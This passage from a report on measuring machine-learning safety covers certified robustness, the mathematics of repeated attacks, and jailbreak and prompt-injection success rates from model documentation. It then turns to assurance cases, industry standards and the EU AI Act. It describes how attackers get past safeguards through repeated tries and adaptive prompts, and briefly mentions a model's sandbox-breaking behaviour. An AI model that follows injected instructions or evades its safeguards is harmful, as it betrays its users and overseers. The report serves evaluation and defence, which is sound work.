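| σ = 1 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

The zeros appear because 10,000 copies can't certify a radius above 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for the first row and 1.6 for the second. The last row is Sun and colleagues' own method. A second smoothed network picks the noise level for each image, and they retrain the classifier to match. The guarantee then holds only within the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of noise level and one for the classifier's answer. The method does better than any single noise level at a radius of 1.75, but worse than the best single level at smaller radii.

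These radii are straight-line distances, while 8/255 limits the change to each value in an image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of 1.74, so the last column is the one to compare with the 8/255 results for computed bounds. The best certified accuracy was 35.49% for computed bounds and 8.83% for smoothing. At 2/255, the distance is 0.43 and the gap is smaller, with 66.04% for computed bounds and 57.02% for smoothing at a slightly larger radius.

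For an ImageNet picture with about 150,000 values, changing every value by 4/255 moves the picture a distance of about 6.1. The largest radius Sun and colleagues report for ImageNet is 2. At that radius, their method certifies 17.0% of images, compared with 74.0% accuracy on unaltered images. With σ = 1, proving a radius of 6.1 would take more than 7 billion copies per image.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying images almost ten times as fast, and with much higher accuracy. When the attacker's limit applies to the sum of all changes, it reports raising certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 29.2% to 81.0% at a radius of 3. The method calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. The ordinary method counts the network's actual answers, so its guarantee holds for any network. A radius calculated from an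 approximation is guaranteed only if the approximation's error is also bounded.

### From test images to future ones

Both methods prove results only for images the tester already has. A certified accuracy of 66.04% means that a verifier finished its proof for 6,604 of 10,000 test images. If those images are a random sample of future ones, the result shows with 95% confidence that the model misclassifies, or an attacker within the limit could make it misclassify, at most about 35% of future images.

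A system could instead calculate a certificate for each new image as it arrives. The certificate would show that small changes to the image can't alter the answer, but not that the answer is right, because nobody has labelled the new image.

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses future inputs by defining the risk of an attack as the probability that the model classifies a random input correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. An attack such as PGD has settings, including the number and size of its steps, and the maximum risk R\* is the risk under the settings that work best for the attacker. A model counts as (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test that has at most a ζ probability of passing a model whose R\* is above α. In the paper's experiments, α is 10% and ζ is 5%.

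The test starts from the assumption that R\* is above α and looks for evidence against it. The tester attacks n random images using settings λ and records the share R̂ on which the attack succeeds. If R̂ is below α, the p-value is

p(λ) = min{ exp(−n·h(R̂, α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) }

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)), and Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n trials that each succeed with probability α. Both expressions limit how likely so few successes would be if the true risk were above α. The model passes if the highest p-value over all settings is at most ζ. With Feng and colleagues' 1,000 ImageNet images, this means that the attack may succeed on about 80 at most, whatever its settings.

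Trying every combination of settings would take too long, so the search uses a method called GP-UCB. It fits a statistical model to the p-values measured so far, then tries the settings for which the predicted p-value plus a margin for uncertainty is highest. The search might miss the worst settings, so the theorem requires a threshold stricter than ζ. The gap between that threshold and ζ shrinks as the search goes on, but the theorem gives the gap only up to an unknown constant, so a tester can't calculate the exact threshold. In a check with 100 combinations of settings, the search gave a higher p-value than trying them all, so its error was on the cautious side.

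Feng and colleagues tested nine models with two attacks that use the model's gradients and two that only query it. Vision transformers did better than ResNets, and within each family larger models did better than smaller ones. Training on attacked images helped but reduced accuracy on unaltered ones. Because every model faced the same number of images and the same α, a lower p-value means that fewer attacks succeeded. The p-values therefore rank the models in the same order as attack success rates would, but the statistical test also supports an inference about future images.

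That statement applies only to the attack tested, at one perturbation limit and with settings from the list. A model that hides its gradients might pass the test against PGD under all settings and still fail against an adaptive attack. The definition of risk also leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack, so a model that is always wrong would pass with a risk of zero. Anyone using the test therefore also needs to check test accuracy. Even if no attack succeeds on any of the 1,000 images, the test can exclude only risks above about 0.3%, which is far higher than the failure rates in safety standards.

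A tester could apply the same statistics to certificates by counting the images for which the verifier has no proof. This method gives the 35% figure above, which covers every attack within the limit but has the weakness of being so high.

### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate does not show that a model is secure. They say it measures the distance to the nearest image that gets a different answer, although researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The current answer may already be wrong. Researchers know the correct label in experiments, but a system in use has only the image it receives. An attacker may have altered that image, and altered images can have certificates too. As an extreme case, they describe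 a classifier that gives every image the same answer, always with a share of 75%. Smoothing certifies all its answers, though most of them are wrong.

They also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a certified radius of 0.5 knows that no alteration shorter than 0.5 will work, so he can skip those and try only larger ones. The group had used certificates to guide attacks this way in earlier work. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

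A certificate also depends on how the perturbation is measured. Cullen and colleagues convert a straight-line radius of 1.74 to only 8/255 per colour value, and they warn that a company may hold a certificate for one measure while its attackers use another. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels by large amounts, which can put the image outside the certified radius. These certificates do not cover backdoors, and their radii are often too small to rule out attacks that people would not notice.

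Their main worry is how people will respond to the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certified may neglect its other defences, creating what they call "security theater". They want researchers to state the limits of each certificate, compare the computing time and memory that different methods need, test on data closer to real uses, and develop code that outsiders can audit. For auditable code, they suggest following the example of privacy software, where work on real systems uncovered attacks based on rounding errors that the theory had not covered.

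A narrow guarantee still removes a class of attacks, as Cullen and colleagues concede. This answers part of their first argument, because an altered image with a misleading certificate is a danger only if the attacker can move images further than the certified radius. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.6. The original image was within 0.5 of the one received, so the model would have given it the same answer, and the attack did not change the result. The model may have misclassified the original too, but that would be an ordinary error.

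Cullen and colleagues respond by repeating that people will think certificates prove more than they do. This objection is about how certificates are presented and doesn't challenge the mathematics. It is also a prediction, since they give no example of a company that dropped other defences because of a certificate, and they say the technology is still far from routine use. A correct proof, unlike a good score in an attack test, holds against every later attack within its limit.

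A proof's usefulness depends on whether real attackers stay within its limit. One set of problems in the 2026 competition replaced arbitrary pixel changes with small camera movements, which are closer to what happens to a real system. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A sticker on a stop sign is also outside an 8/255 limit on pixel changes, so a carmaker worried about stickers would need a certificate for patches.

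## How repeated attempts turn a low failure rate into a likely failure

A proof covers every attempt an attacker could make within its limit. Without one, an attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1−p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1−p)ᵏ

If a model fails each try independently with a small probability p, its chance of failing at least once in k tries depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. That chance is about 63% when k equals 1/p, so a model that fails on one try in 10,000 will probably fail at least once against an attacker who makes 10,000 tries.

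| Chance of success per try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The zero-failure formula also contains (1−p)ⁿ, the probability that a model with failure rate p gets through n tries without failing. At the highest failure rate that n tests without a failure can't exclude with 95% confidence, this probability is 5%, so n more tries would cause at least one failure with probability 95%. For example, after 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 tries of the same kind.

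That is the worst case the test allows. For an observer with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the attacker's chance of success lower, at 50%. To rule out every failure rate that would give the attacker more than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, the tester needs about 300 tests without a failure for each try the attacker gets, or three million for an attacker with 10,000 tries.

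### When the tries are not independent

An image classifier usually gives the same answer to the same picture, so repeating a failed attack does not help. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so one may refuse a request 499 times and answer it on the 500th. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own success probability and treats repeated tries of that request as independent. It counts an attack as successful only if every try works, so its success rate falls as the number of tries grows, even though an attacker who needs only one success becomes more likely to get it.

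Averages over many requests can mislead. Suppose one request in ten works half the time and the other nine never work. On average, 5% of requests work on the first try, and only 10% work at least once in 100 tries. If all ten requests worked 5% of the time, over 99% would work at least once in 100 tries.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate of prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that when the security firm Gray Swan tested such attacks on an Anthropic model, they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every try had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give 38% for ten tries and 99% for 100. The measured rates are probably lower because attacks nearly always failed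 in some scenarios and quickly succeeded in others. An attacker who can choose the scenario could still succeed quickly.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this spread. It assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The tester makes a few tries per request, fits the parameters, and predicts the share of requests that will succeed within N tries:

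1 − [β/(α+β)] × [(β+1)/(α+β+1)] × … × [(β+N−1)/(α+β+N−1)]

If we fit this to the Opus 4.5 results for one and ten tries, it predicts about 85% for 100 tries. That is closer than 99% to the measured 63%, but still much too high.

Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which a program improved its prompts after each attempt, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Five independent tries at 8% would have produced at least one success only 34% of the time. A tester who measures the first try and applies the formula for independent tries will underestimate how often such an attacker succeeds.

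Testing with single prompts misses much of this learning. Cisco (2026) compared single-prompt attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation. Their success rates differed by up to 55 percentage points, and neither kind was always more successful, so testers cannot substitute one rate for the other.

### Rate limits, bans and monitoring

A company that runs the model on its own computers can limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and an account may make 100 a day, the attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding on any given day and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 days. A rate limit therefore mostly delays a successful attack.

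Bans can stop the attacker before he succeeds. If a failed try leads to a ban with probability d, the chance of success before the ban is

p / (p + d(1−p))

With p at 1 in 10,000 and d at 1%, one account has about a 1% chance of succeeding before it is banned. But with 100 accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get another account.

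Monitoring also lets the company fix a weakness before many people use it, which matters because a prompt that works for one person may work for everyone else. According to i-SCOOP, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses a broader range of requests from users OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk, which lowers p for the people likely to make the most tries. None of these measures works against someone who has their own copy of the model.

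### Attack success rates in company documentation

One language model can serve millions of people, so its maker has to count everyone's attempts together. If attackers make a million attempts a day and one in 10,000 works, the model gives 100 harmful answers a day, even if most attackers never succeed. Companies now often report attack success over several attempts in the documents they publish with their models, called system cards or model cards.

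OpenAI reports three kinds of result for GPT-6 Astra. For a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, it gives the share the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training. For attackers who adapt over a conversation, it plots results against the number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Neither test includes the additional safeguards that protect the product. For prompt injection, the share of attacks the model withstood in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures fell about 18-fold, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at the new failure rate would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

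The additional safeguards can lower these rates considerably. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 got past the model. If a separate filter missed one in 100 requests, independently of the model, about one in 1,200 would get past both. As with redundant aircraft software, the combined failure rate would be higher if the same requests tended to defeat both.

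Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results for their recent models on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds.

| Model | Anthropic's figures | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
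| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 7 percentage points, more than the 6.5 points between Opus 5 and Astra. The attacks, the settings or the version of Sol must have differed between the two tests. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026. If Anthropic's version of the test lowered Astra's rate by the same proportion as Sol's, Astra's rate would be about 6.3%, three times the rate for Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore probably harder to attack, though these figures can't show by how much.

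Neither company's figures in the table come with intervals. The precision of OpenAI's estimate depends on how many scenarios the 1,810 attacks cover, because the estimate averages over scenarios and several attacks on one scenario are not independent evidence. If there were only 50 scenarios, for example, the margin of error could be almost eight points either way. An interval would cover only chance variation, not a difference in method like the one that seems to affect Sol.

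A determined attacker can make many more than fifteen tries. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes results for up to 200. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 tries was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 tries failed. Attack success rates can differ widely between products that use the same model, so a buyer needs the rate for the specific product they will use.

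Anthropic has since reported that no attack on Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded in 129 scenarios when two extra layers of protection were on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Without those layers, the success rate was 3.7%. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would rule out only rates above 2.3% at 95% confidence. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had professional attackers test Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments. Failed attacks by skilled people are better evidence than failed random prompts, but these tests still covered only 129 environments.

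Google's documentation is harder to use for this purpose. Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in safety reports and summaries in model cards, and VentureBeat found that the Gemini 3 card gave only relative improvements in resistance to prompt injection. Halving the attack success rate could mean a drop from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%. With ten independent tries, an attacker would succeed at least once 89% of the time at 20%, but only 2% of the time at 0.2%.

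A low attack success rate can also come from blocking too many requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks did nothing to stop attackers, and the improvement would not have been visible from the attack success rate alone.

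### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Before millions of people use its model, a company would like to know how often it will fail. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces only refusals in an ordinary test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that behaviour. Much of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

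Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating those scores to how rare they are:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ, and a and b come from the fit. Extending the line predicts the highest score in a larger set of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then 10⁻² for the top query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top query in 100,000. The small test would probably have produced no harmful answers, even though the larger set would contain a query that works one time in ten.

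The chance of at least one failure across all n queries is

1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ)

which is the formula for repeated tries with a separate probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to work.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many more samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a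 simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated it in 72%.

Forecasts for the most dangerous query were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The worst misses must have involved very small probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below two percentage points. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether some query would work more than half the time.

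These experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and no one has checked whether the forecasts hold that far out. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model, so the forecasts suit a large number of users better than one persistent attacker. They suggest repeating the measurements after release, when the company can use recent queries and needs to forecast only a short way ahead.

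### How AILuminate grades products

Buyers who can't run such tests themselves can check a chatbot's grade on AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics. Grades range from Poor to Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues describe version 1.0, which has 12,000 official prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons keeps these secret so developers can't train on them, and provides another 12,000 for practice. A group of language models judges whether each response violates the rules.

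The top grade requires violations in at most 0.1% of responses, or 12 in 12,000. The other grades compare the product with a reference, based on the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights:

| Grade | Violations |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of responses |
| Very Good | at most half the reference's rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate |
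| Poor | at least 3 times the reference's rate |

A grade of Good therefore means that a product is about as safe as the reference, however often the reference gives violating responses. An unchanged product can drop to a lower grade as the reference improves. Even an Excellent product could give a violating response to one prompt in 1,000. At that rate, a user who sent 1,000 random prompts of the same kind would have a 63% chance of getting at least one violating response.

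The prompt set is large enough for an overall grade but small for individual hazards. If all 12,000 responses are acceptable, the tester can exclude violation rates above 0.025% at 95% confidence. For one hazard, 1,000 acceptable responses exclude only rates above 0.3%, three times the limit for an Excellent grade. Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the judging models a larger source of error than the choice of prompts. The judges tend to be too strict, and the resulting uncertainty can span several grades. Comparing products with a reference that the same judges scored removes part of this bias.

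The grades don't measure resistance to expert attackers. Half the prompts represent people who ask for harmful help directly, and half represent people who know a little about safeguards and give a misleading reason for asking. Each test is one prompt and one response, with no chance to try again. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who adapts to a particular model would get unsafe responses substantially more often, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

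MLCommons has also drafted a jailbreak benchmark, which applies attack techniques to the prompts and measures how far the score falls. All 39 models tested scored lower under attack than in the ordinary test. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the models, so buyers can't yet use its results to choose between products.

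## What certification practice asks for instead

Safety assessors ask for an assurance case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every step. Test results are part of that evidence, but the manufacturer can also point to limits on where the system operates, a second system that catches errors, and checks after release. No single piece of evidence then has to show that the system meets the whole failure-rate target.

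### An assurance case for a road-sign camera

Suppose a carmaker wants approval for the stop-sign camera in Kläs and colleagues' example, which is allowed to miss at most one sign in 500 without a warning. The car also has a stored map of stop signs, and it stops if either the camera detects a sign or the map shows one. The figures in this case are illustrative, except those for the camera's limit and its test.

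| Part of the case | What the carmaker has to show | Where test accuracy enters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car misses at most one stop sign in 50,000 without a warning | It doesn't: the limit comes from a risk analysis |
| Operating limits | The car uses the function only on German roads and with a clean, working camera | The limits define which images belong in the test |
| Data | The labels are correct, and no sign appears in both the training and test images | Faults here would inflate it |
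| Tests | The camera has fewer than 149 misses without a warning in 100,000 fresh images | Directly, for one kind of error |
| Second channel | The map lacks at most one sign in 100, and these are not mainly signs that the camera misses | It covers only the camera |
| Attack trials | Stickers designed against this model rarely work on real signs | It doesn't: this is accuracy under attack |
| Monitoring | The car reports every disagreement between camera and map | Field data gradually replace it |
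| Change control | Every new version of the model goes through the tests again | The old figure no longer applies |

Multiplying the two limits (1/500 × 1/100) gives the claimed one in 50,000. An assessor would ask what could make each row false. For the data row, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pneumonia detector. Its developers had 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in the training and validation data. The model partly recognised patients instead of disease, and its performance fell when the developers later split the data by patient. Photographs of the same stop sign in both sets would inflate the camera's result in the same way.

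Monitoring can supply more data than any test before release. If 10,000 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, the fleet passes 100,000 signs a day, as many as in the whole test. But when the camera and the map both miss a sign, they agree, so the car reports nothing. The claim is about those failures, so the carmaker would also need people to review random stretches of video.

A safety case can look complete and still miss a hazard. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. A carmaker could make the same mistake if it starts from an excellent test score and looks only for evidence that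 agrees with it.

### How one certifier tests AI systems

TÜV AUSTRIA, a company that inspects and certifies products, published a catalogue of audit criteria for machine learning in 2021 and has since audited several systems in use. Schweighofer and colleagues describe its approach. The developer first defines the application domain, including how to draw random samples from it, in enough detail that an outsider could repeat the test. A risk analysis then sets the minimum performance, and the auditors require a statistical test on fresh samples.

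In one worked example, a system must be more than 90% accurate. Suppose it gets 94 of 100 samples right. A system with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so the system fails. If it gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94%, the probability drops to 3.2% and the system passes.

Two hundred samples are enough because the limit is an error rate of one in ten. For a limit of one in a million, the same method would require the millions of samples calculated earlier. The method makes test results more trustworthy, but it doesn't make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate.

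The audit's assessment of attacks has three parts. The developer identifies possible attacks and chooses how to measure the size of an alteration, considers which defences are feasible, and has the model attacked with current methods suited to it. If the developer adds a defence, the audit also measures how much more robust it makes the model. Unlike the accuracy test, this assessment has no statistical pass mark. Schweighofer and colleagues leave data poisoning to future work, so a system could pass while containing a backdoor.

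### Standards for AI in machines and cars

Several standards bodies have written documents to fill the gap that IEC 61508 leaves for machine learning. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the status of the ISO/IEC documents on AI as of July 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write technical standards for aircraft, present a joint draft for aviation in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

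| Document | Status | Test data and sample size | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | Technical report, January 2024 | Describes methods; no requirements | Discusses malicious inputs as a risk |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | In development | To combine requirements, guidance and examples | Considers how security threats affect safety |
| ISO 21448, cars | Published 2022 | The company sets its own target for testing | Excluded |
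| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in cars | Published December 2024 | Data must suit the intended use; no fixed number | Mainly left to security standards |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 | The safety case must justify the testing | Requires a security plan |
| ISO/IEC 24029, neural-network robustness | Series published | Methods of assessment; no pass mark | Methods can cover small alterations |
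| ARP6983/ED-324, aviation | Draft | Requirements on data and performance | Outside the first issue |

None of the published documents sets a number of test samples that every product must pass. They differ mainly in what they expect instead.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. It sorts AI technologies by how well engineers can assure them. For some, existing safety standards are enough. Others need additional methods to reduce the risk, and for the rest no adequate methods are known.

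A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. TS 22440 is meant to supply those requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on much the same subjects as TR 5469. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

ISO 21448 deals with cars that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a car whose undamaged camera misreads a snow-covered sign. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They test the known hazardous ones and search for unknown ones through simulation and road driving. The company chooses an acceptable accident rate and works out the amount of testing from it, which it can do with calculations like Kalra and Paddock's.

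ISO/PAS 8800 applies this standard and ISO 26262 to AI, and calls for an assurance argument about the AI component and its data. UL 4600 goes further and centres the whole standard on the safety case. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address, which partly remedies the failure in the Nimrod case. It also requires companies to track measurements that would reveal a false assumption. For the road-sign camera, one such measurement would be how often it disagrees with the map.

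The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to assess a neural network's robustness by statistics, mathematical proof or experiment. A company that follows the series still has to choose the perturbation limit and the share of inputs that must pass. It could therefore report a correct proof for perturbations of up to 1/255 even if it expects attackers to use stickers.

### Aviation

Aviation software standards expect engineers to trace code back to written requirements. With machine learning, training produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE addresses this by setting controls on the learning process and the data.

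The draft also limits where machine learning may be used. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. Developers can't use it for functions above assurance level C, the level for failures with "major" effects, such as a large increase in the crew's workload. In large aircraft, such failures may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. This is the same limit as SIL 1 in continuous use, and testing for it can take billions of samples. The cap limits the harm an undetected error can do without making the failure rate testable.

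The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. As of August 2025, the two organisations aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG 114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. A new subgroup is working on information security, which the first issue does not cover.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the regulations. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and the third issue of its guidance in June 2026. EASA says the new guidance also covers systems that operate with little or no human involvement. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

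In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking an applicant how it selected and labelled the data, whether its evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions, and how it will notice cyber threats or declining performance in service. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk. A software tool may not need its own approval if somebody independently checks all its output, but it does if its output is used unchecked in safety work.

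### Standards for security

Carmakers handle attackers mainly under ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers list what an attacker might damage, how he could do it and how feasible each attack is. In one common method, they rate feasibility by the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how long he has access to it. Meyers and colleagues tried to measure the attacker's time, but engineers using this method estimate it in broad bands, from a day to more than six months.

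The rating can change quickly. Designing a sticker against an unknown model may take experts weeks, but once they publish the design, anyone with a printer can use it within minutes.

For factories, the IEC 62443 series defines four security levels by the skill, resources and motivation of the attackers a system should resist. The levels are numbered like SILs but do not correspond to failure rates. A controller could therefore be suitable for a SIL 3 function and still have little protection against a skilled intruder.

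Dividing the work this way can leave a gap. The safety team may leave the sticker to the security team because someone put it there deliberately, but the security team may be looking for people breaking into the car's computers, which this attack doesn't involve. An assurance case should therefore name the team responsible for attacks through the camera's view.

Newer security standards cover such attacks explicitly. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, which has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to retirement. The standard addresses risks including data poisoning and prompt injection.

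### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it is measured. Redundancy, such as backup plans, is one way to achieve robustness under the article. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, adversarial examples and other attacks specific to AI, but it sets no error rate, number of samples or perturbation limit.

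Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers certain stand-alone uses, such as recruitment and border control, and the second covers products, or safety components of products, that already fall under EU safety law. A component can qualify because its failure would endanger people, even if the maker intended it for another purpose. The draft guidelines give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, since a fault could cause an explosion.

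The EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone uses to 2 December 2027 and the duties for products to 2 August 2028. The Act applies indirectly to cars and aircraft, because the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those industries. EASA's November 2025 proposal does this for aviation.

European standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a company can check. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the subjects for which the Commission requested such standards.

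The cybersecurity standard is the furthest along of these three. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft sent out for comment in May 2026, has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, stating what the attacker is assumed to know, and setting acceptance criteria. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify it in writing. The draft states that its measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks. It leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. Publication is planned for January 2027.

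Work on accuracy and robustness is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project page gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy standard, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies adopted emergency measures in October 2025 to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. With an August start, the accuracy and robustness standards are unlikely to be ready by then.

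### Should the law set numbers?

Nessler and colleagues argued in 2023 that the draft Act required a lot of documentation but no testable level of quality. They compared AI systems with medicines, whose effects researchers measure in randomised trials. They also objected that the draft required "sufficiently representative" test data instead of fresh random samples. They want every assessment to include the kind of statistical test that TÜV AUSTRIA now requires. One of them works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells such assessments, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on that.

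The final Act meets part of the criticism. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and the Act does not require random samples, so a company could set a low threshold, collect convenient images and pass.

There are good reasons to leave the thresholds out of a general law. The law covers both gas appliances and recruitment software, and an error rate that is acceptable in one may be unacceptable in the other. Industry bodies know how much harm accidents cause and can revise a threshold more easily than a parliament can. The planned accuracy standard will not set thresholds for each industry either, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as not specific to any sector.

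However, leaving the numbers to sector standards works only where such standards exist and contain numbers. Recruitment has no counterpart to IEC 61508. Even for cars, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 let the manufacturer choose its own target. A law could leave the limit to each industry and still require every provider to publish its limit, the population it sampled, the number of samples and the confidence level. The accuracy figure that Article 15 requires does not by itself give a buyer this information.

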